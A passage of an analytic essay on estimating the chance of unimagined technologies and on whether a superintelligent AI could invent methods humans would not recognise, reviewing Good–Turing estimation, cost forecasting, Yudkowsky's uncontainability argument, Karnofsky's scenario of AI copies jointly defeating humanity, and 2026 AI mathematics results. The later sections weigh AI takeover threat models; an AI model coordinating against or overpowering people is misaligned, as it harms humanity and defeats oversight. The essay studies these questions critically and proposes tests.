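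The last column can change the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plan is worth 10 units more than doing nothing in every case the government can describe, and that the government gives the catch-all a probability of 10%. It should still reject the plan if it expects to lose more than 90 units in the catch-all case, because a 10% chance of losing 90 cancels out a 90% chance of gaining 10. If it gives the catch-all only 2%, it should reject the plan only if it expects to lose more than 490 units in that case.

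So a government can sensibly turn down a plan that looks good in every case it can think of. We can work backwards from its refusal to how bad it expects the unknown to be, but this only measures how pessimistic the government is. A reckless government and a timid one could fill in the last column differently without either making a logical mistake.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest using experience to decide when to leave room for surprises. If new or complicated situations have often surprised you, you should expect the next one to surprise you too. They call radical technological change a prime example of such a situation. Most of the people who sent messages between house-sized computers in the late 1960s didn't foresee pocket computers with access to nearly all human knowledge.

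Some people think we can't justify even a rough number. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, a forum post about how to do the most good, argues that the possibilities we know about constrain the ones we don't very little. The known ones are also a biased sample, because we tend to think first of what resembles things we have already seen. The average known possibility may therefore be a poor guide to the average unknown one. The post concludes that our estimates of an action's total value should be extremely imprecise.

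A reply, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats an unimagined possibility as something a person would have worked out with more time or brainpower. On this view, her uncertainty about what further thinking would tell her is ordinary uncertainty, and she can express it with precise probabilities. That describes a chess player well, since all the facts are on the board. It is less convincing for a physicist in 1890 who had never heard of nuclear fission, because more thinking would not have given him the missing fact without experiments.

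### Kinds seen only once

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next item will be of a kind they haven't seen, without saying what it will be. Alan Turing came up with the idea while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and his statistical assistant, I. J. Good, developed it and published it in 1953.

Good's paper uses the example of someone sampling animals of various species. The obvious estimate for any species is its share of the sample. As Gale and Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, point out, simple methods like this can be wildly wrong. An unseen species has a share of zero, although it plainly might turn up tomorrow. Turing and Good looked instead at the species that had appeared exactly once. If *n*₁ kinds have appeared once in a sample of *N* items, the chance that the next item is of a new kind is about

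*n*₁/*N*

To see why, suppose you take one item out of the sample and no other item is of the same kind. That item would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when the item's kind appears once in the sample, so if you take out each of the *N* items in turn, you get *n*₁ surprises.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied related methods to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 14,376 appear only once, so the formula gives a chance of about 1.6% that the next word he wrote would be one he had not used before. In 1985 a scholar attributed a newly noticed poem of 429 words to him. If he wrote it, about seven of its words should be new. Nine were, which is close, but other scholars still dispute who wrote the poem.

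As a made-up example, suppose a historian lists 200 major inventions and the physical principle behind each one. If 30 of these principles appear only once, the estimated chance that the next major invention will use a principle not on the list is 30/200, or 15%.

This estimate is less precise than it looks. Good's abstract, reproduced in *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, says that his methods assume "virtually nothing about the underlying population", but the historian has to make large assumptions before she starts counting. She has to decide, for example, whether a jet engine uses a new principle or the same one as a steam turbine. A colleague who divides the principles more finely might find 60 that appear once, which would double the estimate to 30%. Biologists also disagree about the boundaries between species, but they have debated them for centuries.

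She also can't tell from the 15% how many principles remain. There could be a hundred undiscovered principles, each with a 0.15% chance of being behind the next invention, or a million much rarer ones. So forecasters can't use the 15% to get the total they would need to calculate recall, the share of important inventions that someone had forecast.

### Can we shuffle the inventions?

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell 1992) explains what someone has to believe for calculations like this to make sense. It starts with an 1838 rule by the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Laplace's rule for several possible outcomes requires a complete list of them in advance, and De Morgan added one more category for anything new. If we begin with no known kinds, his rule puts the chance of a new kind after *N* observations at 1/(*N* + 1). For the historian's 200 inventions, that is about 0.5%, compared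 with the 15% we got from the same data.

Zabell describes an urn that produces De Morgan's probabilities. At first it contains only a black ball, and drawing that ball stands for a new discovery. Each time you draw the black ball, you put it back along with a ball of a new colour. If you draw a coloured ball instead, you put it back with another of the same colour. Common colours therefore become more common, while the black ball becomes less likely to be drawn.

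We can also make the black ball more likely to come up by giving it a weight θ, where each coloured ball has a weight of 1. The chance of a new colour after *N* draws is then θ/(*N* + θ). De Morgan's rule is the case where θ is 1. With that weight, 200 draws should produce about six colours on average, only one of which appears once. The historian found 30 principles that appear once, so a weight of 1 doesn't fit her data. A weight of 35 does, since it would produce about 30 of them, and it puts the chance of a new principle at 35/235, or 15%, in agreement with the other method.

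It is still odd to have probabilities for kinds of thing you can't name. Zabell answers that you can give probabilities to patterns instead. If you have never heard of pandas, you can't give a probability to seeing "panda, crow, panda" in an unfamiliar forest, but you can give one to the pattern "something, something different, then the first thing again". If you think a pattern's probability depends only on the sizes of the groups, and not on the order in which their members appear, then a theorem by the mathematician John Kingman implies that you are reasoning as if the frequency of each kind were fixed in advance and you were drawing at random without knowing the frequencies. Some kinds may be so rare that they turn up once and never again.

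This is often reasonable for animals in a forest, since you could shuffle the entries in your notebook without losing much information. But if you shuffle a list of inventions, you may get the integrated circuit before the transistor and the railway before the steam engine. Each invention changes what people can invent next, so the frequencies aren't fixed.

The order also distorts the count of principles that appear once. Some appear once because they are rarely useful, like an unusual word in Shakespeare. The formula treats these the same as principles that appear once because somebody discovered them last year, even though hundreds of inventions may soon use the new ones.

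### New words, new tags and new patents

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, tried to allow for how one new thing leads to others. They used the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the *adjacent possible*, which is everything one step away from what already exists. An app that tells you when your bus is coming was more than one step away in 1980 and became part of the adjacent possible once people carried smartphones.

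Their model is another urn. Each time you draw a ball, you put it back with several more of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, you also add some balls in colours that have never been in the urn, so each novelty makes others possible. If a first appearance adds fewer new colours than the number of copies added after every draw, the number of different colours seen grows as a power of the number of draws, with an exponent below 1. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law. The number grows much more slowly in De Morgan's urn, where each tenfold increase in draws eventually adds a fixed number of colours instead of multiplying the total by a fixed factor.

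A follow-up, *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), reports an exponent of 0.45 for words in the Project Gutenberg collection of books and 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. Ten times as much text therefore contains about 2.8 times as many different words (10^0.45), and ten times as many tags include about 6 times as many different tags (10^0.78). New words and tags keep appearing, but they make up a shrinking share of the total.

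These results show that people can measure a rate of novelty and describe it with a simple law. But the results are only indirect evidence about inventions, because a word counts as new when it first appears in the collection, even if people had known it for centuries.

A forecaster who has the long-term rate of novelties right might still be badly wrong about how long people will have to wait for the next one. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) looks at unbroken runs of new items and unbroken runs of old ones. Runs of new items are very short, but the lengths of the runs of old ones span several orders of magnitude. Systems that look alike by Heaps' law and two related laws can differ in how these runs are distributed.

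Patents are the best long record of inventions themselves. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. They treated each invention as a combination of the codes that the patent office uses to label the technologies in each patent. They found that inventors split their efforts between new combinations and refinements of old ones in a constant proportion, while new codes, which stand for new building blocks, came to appear much more slowly.

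Inventors don't need many new building blocks to keep finding new combinations. A thousand codes can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Most of those would be useless, but even a tiny useful fraction would keep inventors busy for a long time.

If new building blocks are rarer now, we might expect fewer inventions that depend on an unknown principle, which would make forecasting easier. But patent officials create the codes, and they may not add one until enough patents need it, so a radical principle could be filed under an old heading for years. The slowdown may therefore partly reflect how the patent office works. Even if it is real, a single new code can matter more than a thousand others.

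### A list that nobody can write

Kauffman, whose idea inspired Tria's model, argues that we can't assign probabilities to unimagined technologies because we don't have a complete set of possibilities to spread them over. He compares the problem to listing all the uses of a screwdriver. It turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, hold a door open or serve as a weapon, and someone can always find another use when a new situation arises. He thinks the possibilities in evolution and technology can't be listed in advance either.

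One of his favourite stories is about engineers trying to build a tractor. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis they mounted it on. Eventually they noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. A list of uses for engine blocks would not have included holding up a tractor.

Kauffman is right that we can't give a probability to a use that nobody has described. But we can count how often new uses appear without having a full list of possible uses. Someone could go through fifty years of a DIY magazine, note each new use for a screwdriver, and estimate how many new ones the next year's issues will contain. Tria's urn is similar, since its rules set the number of new colours to add but not which colours they are.

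The objection is stronger against the model's rules. The model adds the same number of new colours after every novelty, but electricity made far more inventions possible than the zip did. If Kauffman is right that nobody can work out beforehand what a new thing will make possible, we can't know whether the next one will add three colours or three thousand. The past average may still be useful, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

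### Forecasting a price

The most careful tests in this area concern technologies that already exist. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the cost of a technology by extending its trend, and they also worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost, and assumed that it changes each year by

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

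where μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks don't fade away, so a bad year leaves the cost higher than it would otherwise have been in every later year.

A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The shocks accumulate, which adds *K*²τ to the variance of the error, where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The forecaster may also have misjudged the trend, because she estimated it from only *m* past changes. That mistake is repeated every year, so it adds *K*²τ²/*m*. The total is

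*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Suppose *K* is 0.15, as Farmer and Lafond found for solar modules, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. For a forecast 10 years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 5 = 15. The standard deviation is 0.15 × √15, or 0.58, and since *y* is a logarithm, the cost will typically be within a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8, of the forecast. For a forecast 100 years ahead, the bracket is 100 + 500 = 600 and the factor is about 39. If she expects something to cost £100, the range within one standard deviation runs from less than £3 to more than £3,900.

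Most of the error at 100 years comes from misjudging the trend. With 100 years of data instead of 20, the factor would drop from 39 to about 8. Even if she knew the trend perfectly, the factor would still be about 4.5, because the shocks would accumulate.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. Most were chemicals, but they also included transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and milk. They then forecast costs from various past dates, using only the six years of data before each date. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

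The errors grew with time in about the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what the simple version allowed, so Farmer and Lafond rejected that version. They got a good fit by letting each year's shock partly carry over into the next. This change raises the factor of 1.8 for a 10-year forecast to about 2.2, and the factor of 39 for a 100-year forecast to about 150.

They chose the strength of the carry-over to match the errors, so some of the good fit was to be expected. Estimating it directly from the cost records gave a much smaller value, which did not fit the errors well. Still, one number wouldn't usually be enough to match the errors at 20 different horizons, so the good fit is a real success for the model.

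There is much less evidence about forecasts a century ahead. When Farmer and Lafond included forecasts of up to 73 years, their results hardly changed. But apart from American milk, no technology in their data had more than 40 years of records, so every forecast more than 34 years ahead was about milk. They also cite evidence that computing has improved faster than a steady exponential over long periods, and that Moore's law may only be a good approximation for about 50 years.

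The error estimates also leave out the 13 technologies whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear electricity in 1960 couldn't have known it would be excluded. The estimates may therefore be too small for a technology when we don't yet know whether its cost will fall.

Using a different kind of trend doesn't help much. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units made so far, rather than to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both kinds of trend and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. If one forecast is far too optimistic, the other probably is too, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

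Farmer and Lafond gave a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They expected prices to fall, and prices have fallen a great deal since then. They could make this forecast because they had 33 years of price changes. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no prices, so nobody can make the same kind of forecast for it.

A trend can sometimes continue across a change of technology if it measures what people get rather than how they get it. The cost of computation fell as engineers moved from valves to transistors to microchips, so someone who extended that trend in 1945 could have been roughly right about future computers without imagining a microchip. But this works only for things that people already want and measure, so nobody in 1945 could have extended a trend in the cost of a web search.

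### Checking the numbers

We can check a rate of novelty as Farmer and Lafond checked their price forecasts, by hiding part of the record. The historian could estimate the chance of a new principle from her first 150 inventions, then check it against the last 50. If the estimate is 15%, seven or eight of the 50 should use a principle not found among the first 150. If twenty do, the method has failed. She can run this test without waiting for new inventions, but she would have to sort the inventions without knowing which were the test cases, or she might classify the doubtful ones in favour of her estimate.

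The importance of unimagined technologies is much harder to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new principle has a 99% chance of being worth 1 unit and a 1% chance of being worth 10,000. The average value is then about 101 units. But a historian who studies 100 such principles has a 37% chance of finding none of the valuable ones, in which case she will put the average at 1 and nothing in her records will reveal the mistake. If a few inventions account for most of the benefit or harm, as the history of electricity and nuclear fission suggests, we can know quite well how often new principles appear and still be wrong about their average value by a factor of a hundred.

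We can test a guess about what a missing technology is only after somebody has made the guess, and by then that technology is no longer part of the catch-all. A government considering cooling the planet could therefore defend its figure of 10% by looking at how often large projects had side effects that their planners failed to list. But it would find no similar record from which to estimate whether the loss from the next unlisted side effect will be 9 units or 900.

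## Is our failure to imagine evidence about what superintelligent AI could do?

Some people doubt that a superintelligence could overpower us because they can't think how it would. Others answer that it would use methods nobody has thought of, so our failure to think of one shouldn't reassure us.

That answer is fair, but it doesn't show that the methods exist. Our failure to think of methods that depend on facts we lack is about equally likely whether or not a superintelligence would have such methods, so it is hardly evidence at all. Failing to think of a method is evidence only against methods that people would probably have found by looking.

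### From chess to the real world

Yudkowsky builds his case for strong uncontainability in steps, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. He starts from the point about Deep Blue, that you can't always predict the moves of a program that plays chess better than you. He calls this *Vingean unpredictability*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped create, adds that this applies only if you are predicting without a machine's help.

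This rules out less than it seems to, because you can predict most of a better player's moves and still lose. If you have an 80% chance of guessing each of the player's 40 moves in a game, your chance of guessing them all is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500, and one wrong guess may lose you the game. Yet a spectator who guessed four moves out of five would know a lot about how the better player plays.

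Arbital also points out that the better we think a chess program is, the surer we are that it will win, even as we become less sure of its next move. But skill makes an outcome likely only if the outcome is possible. When only the two kings are left, even the best program can't beat a beginner. People often reason about superintelligence in the same way and conclude that it would find some way to do whatever it wanted, but we often don't know whether an imagined technology is possible.

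The argument also needs a rich domain, one with more options than we can search. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because fewer than 6,000 positions can arise. A child can learn never to lose, and a superintelligence that kept to the game could then only draw with her. Chess has far too many positions to search, and in the real world we can't even list all the options. Yudkowsky expects a superior agent to be harder to predict in richer domains.

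That is plausible, but a large number of options isn't enough. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing matches from heaps. Ten heaps of up to a thousand matches each allow about 10³⁰ positions, yet mathematicians have had a rule for perfect play since 1901 that is simple enough to apply with pencil and paper. A good theory can make even a huge domain manageable. The Carnot limit, for example, applies even to coolers that nobody has designed.

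An agent is strongly uncontainable only if it knows a relevant fact that we don't, and this can't happen in chess. In some endgames, one side can force checkmate only after more than 500 moves, most of which look pointless even to strong players. Nobody can follow such a plan because it is too long to check by hand, but the players aren't missing any fact, and a second computer can check it.

An agent doesn't have to be clever to exploit a fact that people have overlooked. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a computer to evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip by repeatedly keeping and altering the versions that best told two tones apart. The final circuit worked, although some of the parts it needed had no connection to the output. They probably affected their neighbours through some physical effect that the circuit diagram left out. An engineer who saw only the diagram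 would have thought these parts did nothing and rejected the design. The example is small, and the computer found the design by trying thousands of versions on a real chip, not by reasoning from knowledge that people lacked.

| Claim about a superior agent | What it needs | Noughts and crosses | Chess | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can't predict all its moves | More ability than we have | False | True | Probably true |
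| We can't list all its options | A domain we can't search or reduce to a rule | False | True | True |
| We wouldn't recognise its best plan | Relevant facts that it has and we lack | False | False, though some plans are too long to check by hand | Disputed |

The last claim holds in engineering only if there are important facts we haven't discovered, the AI can discover them, and the best designs depend on them. Whether the claim holds may vary by field. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no superintelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We know much less about human psychology, and the tricks that work on people have often surprised us, so a superintelligence might have ways of persuading us that we wouldn't recognise.

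### Is the claim testable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the wider case against building superintelligence can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they say offers parables when it should offer data. They don't demand evidence from a superintelligence, since none exists yet, but they think a credible theory should also make predictions about earlier systems. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares only explain events afterwards.

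Most of their essay is about what AI systems will want. They discuss whether training produces alien motives, whether it resembles evolution, and whether developers can correct problems as they arise. They may be right about all of this, but it doesn't tell us whether a superintelligence could invent things we wouldn't recognise. A system could be hostile and still fight with ordinary rifles, or mean well and cure diseases by methods no doctor understood.

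They do make two points about ability: they object to theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", and doubt that AI will go straight from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity. They say Microsoft is in between, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world.

S.K., a forum writer who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, also writes mostly about motives, and cites a chatbot's obsession with spirals as an example of an alien drive. On ability, S.K. says that rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires showing either that ultrapowerful beings are impossible, which S.K. thinks very unlikely, or that people can easily make them safe. This asks too much, since most people doubt that telepathy exists without being able to prove it impossible.

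Another reader replied to Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that if a danger would appear only in very capable systems, logical arguments about it are still valid without data. Tsiolkovsky argued this way about rockets, but he started from well-tested laws, while the strong claim starts from the much less certain assumption that important facts remain undiscovered.

Another reader suggested that AI might reach a tipping point like the one humans reached. In this reader's account, early humans were cleverer than other animals but not more powerful than all of them together, until one more jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* "wreak havoc across the globe". But people had brains much like ours long before they dominated the planet, so accumulated knowledge may explain the change better than a jump in intelligence does.

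Someone who expects a superintelligence to have unrecognisable weapons and someone who doesn't may make the same predictions about next year's AI. If so, observing that AI won't settle their disagreement, and neither should be very confident. But we can test part of the strong claim now by checking whether experts recognise the best work of existing systems.

### Thinking without experiments

Even a brilliant machine might be unable to get the facts it needs by thinking alone. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly attacks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He says that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body works by reading all the papers and thinking about them. Researchers have to do experiments, and they can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter but without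 a collider would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.

Simulations don't fully solve the problem. Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so researchers then have to check against reality that the missing part didn't matter.

He overstates his case about reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while others found that the blood of patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers and toes, was abnormal in the opposite ways. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments himself, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. But he relied on other people's experiments, and it still took a trial to find out whether he was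 right.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much a machine can learn from old experiments. The developers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. It has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins without a new experiment for each one, though it could not have done so without the earlier measurements.

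Kelly accepts that AI will greatly speed up discovery, partly by asking questions that no human would, and he thinks simulations can pick out the most promising experiments. So he objects mainly to the idea of instant results. That objection doesn't show that we would recognise what a machine invented after running its own experiments. A machine that had run a million experiments we hadn't seen would have more facts that we lack, so its designs might be harder for us to recognise.

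*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes another possible limit. Small errors in a prediction grow over time, so beyond some point extra intelligence may bring little benefit. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, starting with measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend equally good forecasts by only about 20 days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. An agent can partly avoid this limit by choosing plans that need little prediction. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather. The limit is therefore more serious for a long political scheme than for a machine designed to behave predictably.

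### Arguments that need no unknown technology

Some people argue that advanced AI would be very powerful without assuming that it would invent anything we couldn't recognise. Epoch AI, for example, proposes first considering AI workers no better than human experts. If a billion of them could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter systems surely could too. If the expert-level systems would probably fail, the smarter ones might still succeed, but we would know better which abilities the argument depends on.

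This reasoning assumes that the smarter systems are at least as good at everything the project requires. Epoch AI mentions that a superintelligence's abilities might be uneven. The reasoning also assumes that there are as many smarter systems as there would be expert-level ones. If a smarter system needs a hundred times the computing power, computers that could run a billion expert-level systems could run only ten million smarter ones, which might not finish a project full of routine work any sooner.

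In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than humans could defeat us by numbers alone. He leaves aside whether they would want to and asks what would happen if they worked together against us. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives in about 2036, can do anything a person working remotely can do, and costs far more to train than to run. Its developer could then use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until there were billions of them.

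His estimate depends heavily on what it costs to run a copy, and recent prices suggest far fewer copies. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss a batch of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model. The average result took computing power equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At $33 to $333 an hour, running one copy nonstop would cost about $290,000 to $2.9 million a year. If a model cost $10 billion to train (an invented figure), the same money would run only about 3,400 to 34,000 copies for a year.

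These rough figures don't refute Karnofsky, since prices may fall quickly and a copy that solves a research problem in three hours is worth more than one ordinary remote worker. But they do mean his conclusion shouldn't rest on the number of copies. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots, in which case a hundred million of them would produce fewer ideas than a hundred million different people.

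Neither argument supports the strong claim. Karnofsky's copies would win with money, robots and human allies, which is closer to how Cortés won than to winning with a weapon nobody could have imagined. But if either argument is right, AI could be extremely powerful even if the strong claim is false.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open mathematical problems, all written by the unreleased model. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of the roughly 4,000 that the model tried. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), one mathematician says that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for mathematicians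 under 40.

If the proofs are right, the model found things that the best human experts had looked for and missed. This fits Vingean unpredictability very well. Whether the experts could recognise a proof once they saw it is a separate question.

A drawing of an air conditioner doesn't explain why the machine works, but a complete proof is its own explanation. Every fact the reader needs is in the proof or in earlier mathematics that he can look up. Some results are very easy to check. In 1966 two mathematicians disproved a conjecture that Leonhard Euler had made almost 200 years earlier by publishing a single counterexample:

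27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm this counterexample, though nobody had found it by hand. OpenAI's 372 results include 78 counterexamples, many of which are probably much harder to check than this one.

Experts have struggled to read some of the manuscripts. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* retells an article in which Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had asked him to review it. His difficulty was with the writing, so he is more like the chess player who can't follow a 500-move endgame than the householder who has never heard that pressure affects temperature.

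Computers can check proofs that people can't follow. The program Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules, once someone has translated the proof into its language. About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, which a mathematician can trust without understanding.

But Lean checks only the statement that someone has typed in. By its conventions, 2 − 3 equals 0 for whole numbers that can't be negative, and 1 divided by 0 equals 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem into an easy one. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, has a different kind of mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders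 Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem.

Few outsiders had verified any of the results when OpenAI released the manuscripts. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An OpenAI representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said that the company had published about half of the papers without fully verifying them.

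OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A wrong sign had ruined the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. We can't infer the final error rate from the small share withdrawn, because it reflects only the mistakes that OpenAI found almost at once.

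### A result that experts expected to be false

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, one of which comes closer to the strong claim. It concerns puzzles in which you choose "yes" or "no" for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Specialists generally believed this, and hundreds of papers relied on it. OpenAI says its model has found a faster method, which would disprove the hypothesis.

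If someone had shown specialists the method without the proof in September, many would have doubted that it was always that fast, because they believed the hypothesis. If the result is right, they lacked a fact that an AI found without a laboratory. But specialists would need no new physics to understand it, only the proof, which OpenAI has published along with a Lean version. The business site Inc. Russia names three specialists who will lead the checking, two of whom helped to develop the hypothesis.

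Even a correct method of this kind may be useless in practice. A method that takes 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps for *n* variables is faster than exponential time in the relevant sense, but with 1,024 variables it would need about 7 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take more than 200,000 years to finish.

Most of the other results would also change physical technology very little. Aircraft designers have used the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without knowing whether they always have smooth solutions. Another October result is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, is mathematically sound. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, many physicists consider the question largely irrelevant because the theory's predictions already match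 experiments.

Mathematics is also unusually easy for a machine to practise, because the machine can check its work without physical experiments. In November, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to translate proofs into checkable form was changing mathematics. A system that can test a thousand proofs in a day may have to wait a month to learn whether one drug helped a mouse. Its success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would discover new facts about cells or materials.

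### The disputed enzyme

Biology is closer to physical technology, but the best-known biological claim of 2026 is much weaker. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme. The system shares some features with CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

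Biologists easily recognised what Claude had found. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, because they don't demonstrate gene editing. Nobody knows yet what the system does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claims only that the pattern beside it is new.

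Even that may not be new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says that he and his colleagues had studied the enzymes for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. They hadn't published it, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replies that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see those conversations. No one has shown that Mestre's work influenced the result.

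If Claude worked independently, it found in less than a day what a human group had found after years of studying these enzymes. That would be impressive, and it would count against Kelly's low opinion of reading existing data. If Mestre's work did reach the model, the result is weak evidence about Claude's ability to make discoveries. Either way, if Mestre is right about his own research, people had already thought of the idea, so it can't have been beyond them. Biologists will have to do experiments to learn whether anyone can edit genes with the system.

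### What would count as evidence

The mathematical results should raise our confidence in the strong claim about physical technology only slightly, because a machine could be superb at mathematics whether or not important surprises remain in physics and biology. Suppose you give the claim a 50% chance, and you think results like these were 90% likely by now if it is true and 80% likely if it is false. Seeing them should raise your confidence to 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. These numbers are invented, but any similar pair of likelihoods would have a small effect.

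Researchers could test the claim more directly with physical designs. They could ask an AI system for 200 designs of, say, catalysts and electronic circuits, and show them to specialists without explanation. The specialists could use whatever software they liked, and would write down how likely they thought each design was to work. The researchers would then build all 200.

Our confidence in the strong claim should rise if the specialists gave the working designs no better odds than the failures, and fall if they picked out nearly all the designs that worked. The researchers could then explain to the specialists the working designs they had rejected. If the explanations convinced the specialists, they had been missing a fact, like the householder with his sketch of an air conditioner, but if even a patient explanation didn't help, they would be more like the chimpanzee.

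The specialists would also have to judge human designs for comparison. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, although experts thought every one of them worth testing. A specialist who can't tell which of a machine's drugs will work may be just as bad at judging her colleagues' drugs, in which case her failure wouldn't show that the machine's designs rely on anything human experts don't know.

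It would also matter how much better the rejected designs turned out to be. If the best catalyst that the specialists rejected worked a hundred times better than the best one they accepted, we should worry much more about what else we had missed than if it worked 2% better.

A design can look strange to us even when we can predict that it will work. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with an antenna that a computer program had evolved. It looked like a badly bent paper clip, and no engineer would have drawn it, but standard software based on well-known physics could predict that it would work.

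Researchers could repeat the test as AI systems improved. If specialists wrongly rejected 1% of the working designs from one generation of systems, 5% from the next and 20% from the one after that, we would have a good reason to expect them to wrongly reject an even larger share of a superintelligence's designs. If the figure stayed at 1% for years, even as the systems became far better than any human at mathematics and gained their own well-equipped laboratories, unrecognisable technology would look much less likely.
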